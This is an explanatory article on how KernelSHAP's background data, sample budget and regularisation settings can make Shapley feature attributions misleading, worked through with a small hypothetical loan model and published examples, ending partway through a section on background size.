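# How KernelSHAP settings can make Shapley explanations misleading, and how audits can detect it

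## How KernelSHAP turns one prediction into feature scores

KernelSHAP explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score. The score is positive if the feature raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it, and the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and an average one. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, together with shap, an open-source Python library that implements it.

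KernelSHAP treats the model as a black box. It needs only a function that takes rows of inputs and returns outputs, so the same code can explain a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a scoring service whose workings the vendor keeps secret. This is much of its appeal to auditors. But the user has to choose three things that the model does not contain: background data, which defines "an average prediction"; a coalition budget, which limits how many combinations of features the method tries; and a regularisation rule, which can restrict how many features receive a score. The scores depend on all three, and a poor choice can produce misleading scores that look normal.

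KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in a 1953 paper on games with many players. They divide the proceeds of a joint effort among players who contributed unequally. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the prediction is what they produced together.

### A loan model small enough to solve by hand

A hypothetical lender's model computes a refusal score from three yes-or-no inputs: A (short employment), B (existing debt) and C (a flag on the applicant's postcode).

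f = 0.1 + 0.2·B + 0.4·A·C

Existing debt adds 0.2 to the refusal score regardless of the other inputs. Short employment and the postcode flag together add 0.4, only when both are present. The applicant has all three, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the score is 0.7.

KernelSHAP explains the prediction of 0.7 by comparing it with the base value, which is the model's average output on the background data. The values in the background rows also stand in for any feature that a calculation leaves out. Here the background is the single row (0, 0, 0), an applicant with none of the three marks. The model returns 0.1 for this row, so KernelSHAP divides the remaining 0.6 among A, B and C.

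Changing one feature at a time does not divide the 0.6 correctly among the features. Removing A from the applicant lowers the output by 0.4, removing B lowers it by 0.2, and removing C lowers it by 0.4. These add up to 1.0 because the joint effect of A and C is counted twice. Adding each feature alone to the background row raises the output by 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. The total is then only 0.2 because the joint effect is left out.

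To do better, one has to look at the combinations in between. A coalition is a subset S of the features that keep the applicant's values while all the others take background values. Its coalition value v(S) is the model's average output under that replacement:

v(S) = (1/N) · Σₖ f(x on S, rₖ elsewhere)

where x is the instance to explain and r₁ to r_N are the background rows. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the same thing as an expectation over the features outside the coalition. (Lundberg and Lee first defined v(S) by conditioning on the features in S, and reached this simpler replacement by assuming that the features are independent.)

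Three features make 2³ = 8 coalitions. The empty coalition has the base value, 0.1, and the full one has the prediction, 0.7. The other six are these:

| Coalition | Input row (A, B, C) | Coalition value |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | (1, 0, 0) | 0.1 |
| {B} | (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 |
| {C} | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 |
| {A, B} | (1, 1, 0) | 0.3 |
| {A, C} | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| {B, C} | (0, 1, 1) | 0.3 |

### Averaging over every order

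The features can be switched one at a time from their values in the background row to the applicant's values. The change in output from each switch can depend on which features were switched before it. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from switching it, taken over all possible orders.

Three features can be switched in six orders. Switching A adds 0.4 in the three orders where it comes after C and nothing in the other three, so A adds 0.2 on average. Swapping A and C in this argument gives 0.2 for C as well. B adds 0.2 in every order, so the Shapley values are (0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

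Nobody wants to list the orders for a larger model, since ten features already have 3,628,800 of them. The standard formula groups together all orders in which the same features come before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ D∖{i} of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

D is the set of all d features and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S precede i. With d = 3 it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. For A, with the values from the table:

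- S empty: 1/3 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0
- S = {B}: 1/6 × (0.3 − 0.3) = 0
- S = {C}: 1/6 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.067
- S = {B, C}: 1/3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.133

The sum is 0.2, as before. For B all four differences are 0.2, so any weighted average of them is 0.2 too.

The three scores sum to 0.6, which is the prediction minus the base value. This property, additivity, holds for every model. Within any single order, the changes lead from the base value to the prediction, so they sum to the difference between them, and averaging over orders preserves that sum. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) call it completeness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

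Lundberg and Lee also prove a uniqueness result, which people often use to support more than it shows. Only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two further properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every coalition, its score does not fall. But the theorem takes the coalition values as given. Replacing the background row changes the table above, and a different set of scores then becomes the only one with all three properties. The theorem determines how to divide the gap only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey describe that decision as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

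### The same scores from a weighted regression

The formula uses the value of every coalition, and d features form 2^d coalitions. Twenty features form 1,048,576, and each coalition's value requires one model output per background row. With 100 rows, explaining a single decision takes about 105 million outputs.

KernelSHAP avoids this by recasting the problem as a regression, which one can fit to a sample. Lundberg and Lee took the idea from LIME, an earlier method that approximates a complicated model near one input by a simple linear one. The linear model here has one coefficient per feature and knows nothing about a coalition except which features are in it:

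g(S) = β₀ + Σ over i in S of βᵢ

The regression chooses the coefficients that bring g(S) as close as possible to v(S), by minimising a weighted sum of squared differences over the coalitions. In LIME the weights are a matter of judgement, and for that reason its coefficients are not in general the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed which weights make them so. A coalition of size s must have the weight

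w(s) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, s) · s · (d − s) )

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size (it has nothing to do with feature C). Their theorem comes with a condition on regularisation: the penalty on the coefficients must be zero.

The weights vary widely with coalition size. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature has weight 1/15, while a coalition of seven has about 0.00004, roughly 1,700 times less. Part of this gap arises because there are 6,435 coalitions of size seven and only 15 of size one, but even the total weight of all size-seven coalitions is only a quarter of the total for single-feature coalitions. The smallest and largest coalitions are also the easiest to interpret, because they show the effect of adding one feature alone or leaving one out.

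At s = 0 and s = d the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. An infinite weight allows no miss at all, so the fitted model must match the base value and the prediction exactly:

β₀ = v(∅) and β₁ + … + β_d = v(D) − v(∅)

In practice, a program imposes these two equations as constraints and uses them to eliminate two unknowns, which avoids calculating with infinite weights. The second constraint is additivity, which follows from averaging over orders in the Shapley formula but is imposed directly on the coefficients here. Covert and Lee point out that evaluating the empty and full coalitions is enough to satisfy both constraints. This matters for auditing because KernelSHAP will return scores with the correct sum even when a run provides almost no information about the coalitions in between.

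We can work through the loan model's regression in full. With d = 3, the weight is 2/(3·1·2) = 1/3 for single features and 2/(3·2·1) = 1/3 for pairs, so all six coalitions count equally. With coefficients a, b and c for the three features, the constraints fix β₀ = 0.1 and a + b + c = 0.6.

The fitted value for {A} is 0.1 + a and the true one is 0.1, so the miss is a. In the same way {B} has a miss of b − 0.2, and {C} a miss of c. For the pairs the constraint helps. The fitted value for {A, B} is 0.1 + a + b, which equals 0.7 − c, against a true value of 0.3, and the miss is 0.4 − c. For {A, C} it is 0.2 − b, and for {B, C} it is 0.4 − a. The quantity to minimise, leaving out the common factor of 1/3, is

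a² + (a − 0.4)² + 2·(b − 0.2)² + c² + (c − 0.4)²

The sum of the terms in a is smallest at a = 0.2, halfway between 0 and 0.4. The sum of the terms in c is likewise smallest at c = 0.2, and the term in b is zero at b = 0.2. These values sum to 0.6, as the constraint requires, so the regression returns the Shapley values (0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

The linear model does not fit the data well, though. With these coefficients, it gives 0.3 for {A}, where the loan model gives 0.1, and it is also off by 0.2 for {C}, {A, B} and {B, C}. No coefficients could fit all six, because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce an effect that needs A and C together. A poor fit in this regression measures interaction between features, which the scores reduce to one number per feature, so it does not indicate a mistake in the scores.

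One can also see from the algebra where each score comes from. Covert and Lee give a closed-form solution, and when every coalition takes part it rearranges to

βᵢ = (v(D) − v(∅))/d + (mᵢ − m̄)/k

Here mᵢ is the weighted average of v(S) − v(∅) over all coalitions except the empty and full ones, counting those without feature i as zero; m̄ is the mean of the mᵢ; and k is a constant that depends only on d (it is 1/3 for three features). Each feature's score therefore starts at an equal share of the gap and moves up or down according to whether the coalitions that contain it have higher or lower values than those that contain the other features. In the loan model all three averages equal 0.1, so each feature gets a third of 0.6, or 0.2. Without the constraint on the sum, but with β₀ still fixed at 0.1, the best fit is 0.12 for each feature, a total of 0.36. The constraint adds the remaining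 0.24 in equal parts.

### What the shap library does, in order

In practice d is usually larger than three, so the library has to limit its computation. The SHAP documentation for the class KernelExplainer lists its methods, including varying_groups, allocate, addsample, run and solve, but doesn't explain the order in which they call one another. Their names suggest the sequence below, and most of it follows from what each step needs as input. If an audit depends on a detail of this sequence, it can be checked in shap/explainers/_kernel.py in the installed version, since behaviour changes between releases.

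1. **Find the features that differ from the background.** If a feature has the same value in every background row as in the explained instance, replacing it changes nothing. Its exact score for that background is zero, and the library can leave it out of the regression. The loan applicant differs from the background row in all three features, so all three stay in.

2. **Choose the coalitions.** The user sets their number with the parameter nsamples. The default, 2,048 plus twice the number of features, is far more than the six that the loan model has. Where the budget falls short of the full set, the method has to work from a sample. In Covert and Lee's account of the algorithm, it draws coalitions at random with probabilities proportional to the kernel weights.

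3. **Evaluate the model.** For each coalition the library builds one artificial input per background row, with the applicant's values inside the coalition and that row's values outside it, then runs the model and averages the outputs. Six coalitions and one background row make six inputs. With 100 background rows there would be 600.

4. **Select features.** An L1-penalised regression, which drives weak coefficients to exactly zero, can choose which features stay in. Since version 0.47.0 the default has been to keep ten, so a three-feature model loses nothing here.

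5. **Solve the regression.** The library fits the weighted regression to the features that remain, under the constraint on their sum.

6. **Return the scores.** Features that dropped out along the way get zero. The user receives an array with one number per feature, and each row of it sums to the model's output minus the expected value, which is the library's name for the base value.

The course notes *SHAP Computation* rebuild the method in Python, using much the same steps, and check the result against the shap package. Their code sets up a table of coalitions, a list of kernel weights and one copy of the background data for every coalition, then draws random subsets and fills in the replaced inputs. This supports the arithmetic of step 3, but it is only indirect evidence for the sequence inside the library. Descriptions of nsamples differ. The SHAP documentation defines it as the number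 of times to re-evaluate the model for each prediction. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the manual page of another library that offers the method, defines it as the number of subsets, which agrees with the copying in the course notes. A budget of 2,000 with 100 background rows therefore means about 200,000 rows through the model. People who find that too slow may cut the budget or the background, but either cut can change the scores.

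The returned array does not record the earlier steps, so a zero may mean that the model ignores the feature, that the feature matched the background in step 1, or that the selection in step 4 removed it. The explainer object has attributes for settings such as nsamples and l1_reg, but a chart of scores pasted into a compliance file does not include them.

### Two ways for a score to be unfaithful

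Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model does. A score can be unfaithful in two separate ways, which need very different remedies.

A correct Shapley value may not answer the auditor's question. KernelSHAP aims to recover the exact Shapley values for a given model, instance and background, and in the loan example it does, giving the postcode flag 0.2. But suppose the auditor wants to know how far this applicant's refusal score would fall if the flag were cleared. The model's output would fall by 0.4, from 0.7 to 0.3, so an auditor who took the Shapley value as the answer would understate the effect by half. The two figures differ because the flag acts together with short employment, and the Shapley value splits their joint effect between them.

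Changing the output scale can have a similar effect. For probability outputs, the SHAP documentation describes a setting that expresses the scores in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If we treat the lender's refusal score as a probability and apply this setting to the same applicant and background row, the exact scores become about 1.18 for existing debt and 0.93 each for short employment and the postcode flag, so debt now ranks first instead of level with the others. Both sets of scores are correct for their own scale, but the main reason someone gives for a refusal would depend on a setting that the finished chart may not mention.

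Sarpong and Commey argue that every feature-attribution method relies on such assumptions, and that a score has meaning only relative to them. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because the comparison was between methods, it doesn't measure how much KernelSHAP's own settings matter, but it does make it hard to treat any one set of scores as "the" importance of the features. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading scores as causal effects in the world. Even the fall of 0.4 describes only the lender's formula, and can't be used to judge whether people in flagged postcodes repay their loans.

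The other failure is estimation error, the difference between KernelSHAP's output and its target. In the loan example it is zero, because six evaluations cover every coalition between the empty and the full one. It arises when the regression uses only a sample of coalitions. Some features then appear more often than others, or always appear with the same other features, so the formula with the single constant k no longer applies. Covert and Lee prove that the estimate converges to the exact Shapley values as the sample grows. They could not prove that it is unbiased at a finite sample size, so they tested it by explaining one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times. Nearly all of the error was variance between runs, and the bias was negligible. They report similar results for further examples and two other datasets. This suggests that much of the error from sampling should show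 up as disagreement between repeated runs.

Using more coalitions reduces estimation error, while choosing a better background changes the target being estimated. Neither can substitute for the other, so the scores can still mislead if the target is unsuitable or the regression has too few coalitions. Additivity doesn't rule out either problem, because many different sets of scores have the same sum. For the loan applicant, the scores (0.6, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.6) and (−1, 2.6, −1) also sum to 0.6.

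We call a setting "degenerate" when some scores no longer depend on how the model uses the feature, or when the evaluations don't determine the scores, so that many different answers fit equally well. No formal threshold separates these settings from ones that only make the scores a little worse. The same setting can be degenerate for one applicant but not another, or for only one feature.

Each of the user's three choices can make the scores misleading. The background data changes the Shapley values being estimated, because it enters every coalition value. The coalition budget and regularisation affect the estimate itself. With too few distinct coalitions, the regression has fewer independent equations than unknowns. Under Lundberg and Lee's theorem, the regression recovers the Shapley values only when the regularisation penalty is zero. If the selection step drops a feature that the model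 uses, that feature's score is exactly zero, and its share moves to the remaining features because the sum of the scores is fixed.

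## Background data that hides a feature's effect

KernelSHAP explains a prediction by comparing the instance with background data. If a feature has the same value in the instance and in every background row, its Shapley value is exactly zero, however strongly the model relies on it.

The proof compares v(S) with v(S ∪ {i}) for any coalition S without feature i. For each background row, v(S) uses the row's value of feature i and v(S ∪ {i}) uses the instance's value. These values are the same, so the model receives the same input and returns the same output both times. The difference is therefore zero for every S, and so is the Shapley value, which is a weighted average of these differences. This holds for any model. If the lender raised the joint effect of short employment and the postcode flag from 0.4 to 400, the flag would still score zero against a background in which everyone has the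 flag.

Both the shap library and SHAP code in an Apache repository can leave such features out before computing any scores. Sampling more coalitions will not change the feature's score of zero, because zero is the target value, not an estimation error. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that different backgrounds define different target Shapley values.

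People may take these zeros as evidence that the model ignores the feature because they misread a related guarantee. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that a feature the model never uses scores zero under every background. The theorem doesn't imply that a feature scoring zero is unused, because a feature the model uses also scores zero when the explained input and every background row share its value.

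### One applicant and eight possible reference rows

The loan applicant has short employment (A), existing debt (B) and the postcode flag (C), and the model gives a refusal score of 0.7. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight different rows, so we can list the exact scores against each.

| Reference row (A, B, C) | Base value | Sum of scores | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
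| (0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With (1, 1, 1) as the reference, the background equals the instance, so the base value equals the prediction and every score is zero. This mistake is easy to catch by comparing the base value with the prediction.

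The references (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) each differ from the applicant in only one feature, so that feature receives the whole difference in score. Against (1, 1, 0), the postcode flag gets 0.4, which is how far this applicant's score would fall if the flag were cleared. Against (0, 1, 1), short employment gets 0.4 in the same way. Both values are the same joint effect of A and C, which is credited entirely to one feature under each of these two references.

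The row (0, 0, 1), which describes someone with long employment and no debt who lives in a flagged postcode, should worry an auditor more. Because C is already 1 in the reference, switching A to the applicant's value adds 0.4 in every order. B adds 0.2 as before, and switching C changes nothing. The scores are (0.4, 0.2, 0), so the flag's 0.2 is now attributed to short employment.

These scores pass two quick checks. They still sum to 0.6, as additivity requires, and the base value is still 0.1, because the flag raises the output only when employment is also short, which it isn't in the reference. Someone who knows only the prediction, 0.7, and the base value, 0.1, can't tell whether the flag's score should be 0, 0.2 or 0.4.

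Hentschel (2026) gives the general reason in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*. The base value depends on the background only through its average prediction, while the values of the coalitions between the empty and the full one depend on the whole distribution of its rows. An additivity check can't detect the problem either, because additivity holds for any background. Hentschel explained a neural network that recognises handwritten digits using five different backgrounds, ranging from a single black image to selected training images. Once he switched off the library's default L1 penalty, all five sets of scores satisfied additivity to numerical precision, but the scores against the black image were on average about 40 to 55% larger than those against the other backgrounds.

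A feature can also score zero when its values vary in the background data. Suppose we explain the output of 0.3 for an applicant with long employment, existing debt and the flag, (0, 1, 1), using long-employed people from flagged and unflagged postcodes as the background. The flag affects the output only when employment is short, and neither the applicant nor anyone in the background has short employment, so the flag scores zero. This is accurate for the applicant, whose output would stay at 0.3 without the flag. But an auditor who checked only long-employed applicants against this background would wrongly conclude that the lender doesn't use postcodes.

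### How the scores average over many rows

Most backgrounds have more than one row. Merrick and Taly prove that the scores for such a background are the average of the scores against each row alone. We can therefore use the table above to calculate the applicant's exact scores for any background if we know how often each kind of row occurs in it.

Suppose a share p of the rows is (0, 0, 1) and the rest are (0, 0, 0). The scores are

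(1 − p)·(0.2, 0.2, 0.2) + p·(0.4, 0.2, 0) = (0.2 + 0.2p, 0.2, 0.2(1 − p))

When half the background has the flag, this gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). When 90% of the rows have it, the scores are (0.38, 0.2, 0.02), and the postcode flag almost disappears on a bar chart. The base value is 0.1 for every p. The model doesn't change with p, and clearing the flag would always lower this applicant's refusal score by 0.4.

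So as a lender flags more of its applicants, the flag affects more people but seems to matter less in each explanation. A background drawn from one branch in a mostly flagged city would have this effect, even if nobody filtered it by postcode.

Merrick and Taly show the same effect in a hypothetical hiring model for a moving company. The model uses two inputs, whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well. In the population, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The model recommends only men who lift well, so both features are equally necessary. But for a man who lifts well, the exact scores under KernelSHAP's definition are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting well.

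These numbers follow from the averaging rule. The man differs from a woman who isn't a good lifter in both features, so each gets 0.5. He differs from a man who isn't a good lifter only in lifting, which gets the full 1. He doesn't differ from another man who lifts well, so both features get 0. Weighting these values by each group's share of the background data gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for being male and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45 for lifting. The company would never hire a woman under this model, but the explanation gives sex only a ninth of the weight of lifting.

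A second model in the same example recommends every man and no woman. Being male scores 0.1 and lifting scores 0. The ranking is right this time, but 0.1 looks harmless even though the model uses only sex. The score is small because the base value is already 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 to divide between the features.

Merrick and Taly show the same problem with real data from the Adult Income dataset, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They explained a surprisingly low prediction for a well-educated person with no capital gains. More than 90% of the people in the dataset also have none, and the average score for capital gains was only −0.03. They then computed the scores against each reference separately and grouped the references that gave similar scores. In one group, with 4.4% of the references and an average prediction of 0.99, capital gains scored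 −0.70. This group accounts for almost all of the average, since 4.4% of −0.70 is −0.03.

The scores of −0.03 and −0.70 explain different comparisons, so the larger one is not necessarily the true effect, nor the smaller one a distortion. Most people have no capital gains, so having none is a poor explanation of why this person differs from most people, but a good explanation of why they differ from people with very high predicted chances. Merrick and Taly also tried drawing each reference value uniformly from the feature's whole range, which gave nearly every reference some capital gains. The score then jumped to −0.79, and the other features' scores were close to zero. They regard this as an artefact of comparing the person with kinds of people who hardly exist.

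Averaging can also hide a feature when its scores against different background rows have opposite signs. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycles. The hour of the day had an average score of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. But the hour had the largest score, in absolute value, against more than 60% of the individual background rows, and its large positive and negative scores had cancelled out. This can easily happen in a model with hours, ages or temperatures, but not to the loan applicant, who has all three marks, because none of them ever lowers the refusal score.

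### Zero as the reference value

An all-zero row is an obvious choice of reference, and it is the default for the KernelSHAP class in pnpxai, a library for explaining PyTorch models. With this reference, a feature that is zero in the instance never receives any credit, for the reason given at the start of this section. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) calls this the zero-baseline insensitivity problem.

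A second loan applicant has short employment and existing debt but no postcode flag, (1, 1, 0), and the model returns 0.3. The scores are (0, 0.2, 0) against a reference of (0, 0, 0), so the postcode seems to have played no part. They become (0.2, 0.2, −0.2) against (0, 0, 1). The negative score reflects what the applicant gained from living in an unflagged postcode, since the output would have been 0.7 with the flag. An all-zero reference can show the flag's effect only on the people it harms, so it never shows the benefit of not having it.

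The result also depends on what zero means. Suppose the lender stores the same information the other way round, as "postcode not flagged", and adjusts the formula so that every applicant gets the same refusal score as before. The first applicant's row becomes (1, 1, 0), and the all-zero row now describes someone from a flagged postcode. Recoding the column changes the applicant's feature scores from (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2, 0), so the postcode's score drops to zero.

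*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. The paper explains the same man's prediction twice against an all-zero reference. Gender's score is 0 when men are coded as 0 and −10 when they are coded as 1.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list a property called affine scale invariance: shifting or rescaling a feature leaves its score unchanged, as long as the instance, the model and the reference are all converted together. Exact Shapley values computed against a single reference have this property. Both examples go wrong because the instance and model are converted but the reference stays at zero, which now means something different. An audit record should therefore describe the reference as "an unflagged postcode" rather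 than "0".

Many modellers standardise their features by subtracting the mean, so zero stands for the average, and any feature on which this person is average gets an attribution of zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues also show this with a man of average height and weight. Both features get zero attribution against a mean reference, even though the model uses them.

In images, the zero reference is usually black. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) compared explanations of an image classifier that used an all-black reference with those that used 1,000 random training images. Dark pixels received little credit with the black reference, even though the images contained many of them, but a large share with the training images. The experiment used DeepSHAP, a faster method for neural networks, but the same bias appeared with IME, which like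 KernelSHAP treats the model as a black box. A perfectly black pixel necessarily scores zero against a black reference, but the importance of the dark parts of the images was judged only by eye.

### The case for a narrow background

Merrick and Taly make a good case that the user should first decide what question to ask and then choose background rows to fit it, even if that makes the background narrower. They cite psychology research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and that the contrast has to be relevant. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know what separates it from the essays that got an A−. Comparing it with all the essays, including the failures, mixes in differences the student didn't ask about.

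The test used a model that predicts loan defaults, trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club. One high-income borrower had a predicted default risk of 0.28 and was rejected under a rule that accepts only 15% of applications. The table gives the borrower's Shapley scores against all applications and against only the accepted ones.

| Feature | All applications (base value 0.14) | Accepted applications (base value 0.05) |
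|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address feature | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Comparing this borrower only with successful borrowers reveals the effects of three features that seemed irrelevant when the background included everyone. The differences are small in absolute terms, and recently opened accounts remain the main factor with either background.

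Sundararajan and Najmi even recommend, for some purposes, the setting that produces exact zeros. An applicant refused a loan gains little from hearing that a lower age would have helped. They suggest a reference that matches the applicant on every fixed feature, such as age, so that the scores cover only features the applicant can change.

For the loan applicant who can't move house, that reference is (0, 0, 1), which gives scores of (0.4, 0.2, 0). These scores are good advice because, as long as the flag stays, longer employment would lower the refusal score by 0.4 and clearing the debt would lower it by 0.2. The scores against (0, 0, 0) would understate the gain from longer employment by half.

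The same scores would be useless in an audit for discrimination. They show short employment as the main reason for the refusal, but the model penalizes short employment only for applicants who live in a flagged postcode. Because the background data is matched on postcode, the scores hide this unequal treatment and attribute its effect to a feature that sounds legitimate.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee meet the same trade-off in medicine. They explain a model's prediction of fifteen-year mortality, made from survey data, for a 74-year-old man. Age and sex dominate the explanation when the background data is the general population. When it includes only older men, sex no longer contributes and age matters less. Physical activity becomes much more important, because an active man of 74 stands out more among his peers than among people of all ages. Chen and colleagues recommend forming such groups by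 clustering people on meaningful features that nobody can change, such as age and sex, and they consider the lower scores for those features an advantage.

They support this with a test that masks features in order of their scores, replacing each with its average among older men. Scores computed with the subgroup background identified the influential features much better than scores computed with the general population. But the replacement values come from the same subgroup, so the test can only show that a subgroup background suits questions about that subgroup. It doesn't show that the subgroup is the right comparison for checking whether the model treats men and women alike.

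No theorem determines which comparison to use. Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness result for scores against a single reference row, but they assume that row has already been chosen. They also find that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem needs symmetry as an additional condition. Without it, one could always switch the features in the same order and score each feature by the resulting change in output. In the order A, B, C, the loan applicant would get (0, 0.2, 0.4) against the all-zero row. These scores satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but they aren't the Shapley values.

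The SHAP documentation bases the choice of background mainly on problem size. It suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. Computing time is a fair reason to use a smaller background, but the documentation gives no criterion for picking the single reference, and a single row is also the background most likely to produce attributions of exactly zero. If 90% of applicants have the flag, a row drawn at random will share it with our applicant nine times out of ten. A single reference is sound when someone can explain why that row is the right comparison.

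### A background of typical predictions

People often ask why a model produced a particular output instead of its usual one. No subgroup is an obvious background for this question, so Hentschel proposes a way to select one. He computes the model's average prediction over the data and takes the observed rows whose predictions are closest to it, for instance the nearest 100. He then shifts this window of rows slightly until their average prediction matches the overall average as closely as possible. The resulting background contains only real observations, and repeating the procedure with the same data and model gives the same rows.

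Each row in Hentschel's background has a prediction close to the average, whereas the whole dataset reaches the same average by mixing high and low predictions. His main illustration is the regression f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, which has an average output of 2. A single artificial reference point with an output of exactly 2 gives average scores of 1.68 for x₁ and −1.62 for x₂. His background of 101 observed rows, also with an average output of 2.00, gives 0.62 and −0.56. The artificial point's scores mainly reflect its distance from most of the data.

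Hentschel's method can still hide a feature's effect in the loan model. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 0.3, and the kinds with exactly that output are (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), all of which have existing debt. Averaging their three rows of the table gives our applicant scores of (0.2, 0, 0.2), while the full population gives (0.15, 0.1, 0.15). In both cases the base value is 0.3 and the scores sum to 0.4. Existing debt scores zero against Hentschel's background, even though it adds 0.2 to the refusal score of everyone who has it.

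This happens because selecting rows by their output also selects them by the features that drive the output. An exact zero is unlikely with continuous features, but a milder version of the effect appears in Hentschel's regression, where the selected rows have higher values of x₂ than the data as a whole. He also warns that few rows may lie near the average prediction, in which case the window has to be wider, and he advises reporting the remaining gap. His evidence is two examples, one of them synthetic, and neither tests whether people understand a model better with this background. This background is a reasonable default for his question, but I would not use it to check a model for a forbidden feature.

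### When a zero misleads an audit

An attribution of zero for the postcode flag is correct if the model ignores the flag. It is also correct if we are comparing people who all have the flag, for example to explain why this applicant scored worse than a neighbour, because their shared postcode can't explain the difference. The postcode also doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what they could change without moving.

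Most audits of postcode use ask something else, and different questions call for different reference rows:

| Question about the applicant | Reference row | Score of the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the refusal score higher than for someone with none of the marks? | (0, 0, 0) | 0.2 |
| How much would the score fall if only the flag were cleared? | (1, 1, 0) | 0.4 |
| What could the applicant change while staying at the same address? | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

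Whether the model uses postcodes at all is a question about the model, and one explanation can answer it in only one direction. Under Merrick and Taly's theorem, an unused feature has a Shapley value of zero against every background, so an exact score other than zero proves that the model uses the flag. A zero leaves the matter open until the auditor knows which values the background rows had. (The later selection of features by an L1 penalty can also produce an exact zero, for reasons unrelated to the background.)

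The lender could therefore file a chart with a base value of 0.1, a prediction of 0.7 and scores of (0.4, 0.2, 0), and say that the postcode contributed nothing to the refusal. Every number would be correct relative to a reference applicant from a flagged postcode. But the refused applicant would have had a refusal score of 0.3 with an unflagged postcode.

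## Backgrounds that are too small or summarised

An auditor who has found the right comparison group often can't use all of it because that would take too much computation. With ten features and 36,000 background rows, a single explanation requires about 37 million model outputs, compared with about 100,000 for 100 rows. Users therefore shrink the background. Some draw rows at random, which makes the scores vary from one draw to the next. Others replace the rows with a few averages, which makes the scores steadier but measures them against a different background.

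### How the error depends on the number of rows

If the model's output for a coalition S has standard deviation σ_S across the whole comparison group, the coalition value estimated from K random rows has a standard error of σ_S/√K. Only the full coalition has no such error, because it takes no values from the background.

Every coalition value uses the same K background rows, so the errors in those values are correlated, and it is easier to calculate the error in the scores directly. Under Merrick and Taly's averaging rule, a feature's exact score is the mean of its scores against each background row alone. Its standard error is therefore σᵢ/√K, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of those single-row scores. Using four times as many rows halves the error and quadruples the computation. Sampling the rows doesn't bias the scores, which equal those for the whole group when averaged over many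 samples.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which the effect of background size is easy to check. The model adds four inputs, the instance is (1, 2, 3, 4), and the background has 100 rows of values drawn evenly between 0 and 10. Because the model is a sum, each feature's score is its value minus its background mean, so with unlimited rows the scores would be −4, −3, −2 and −1. The toolkit returned −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. The standard error of each background mean is 0.29, and the actual errors range from 0.07 to 0.34. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take about 10,000 rows.

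A larger coalition budget doesn't help here, because the sampled rows define a target of their own.

Geada and colleagues also warn that a random sample can leave out less common values. If a share q of the rows has some value, K random rows all lack it with probability (1 − q)^K:

| Share of rows with the value | Missing from 10 rows | Missing from 100 rows | Missing from 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
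| 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the rare value of a yes-or-no feature is missing and the applicant has the common one, the feature scores exactly zero.

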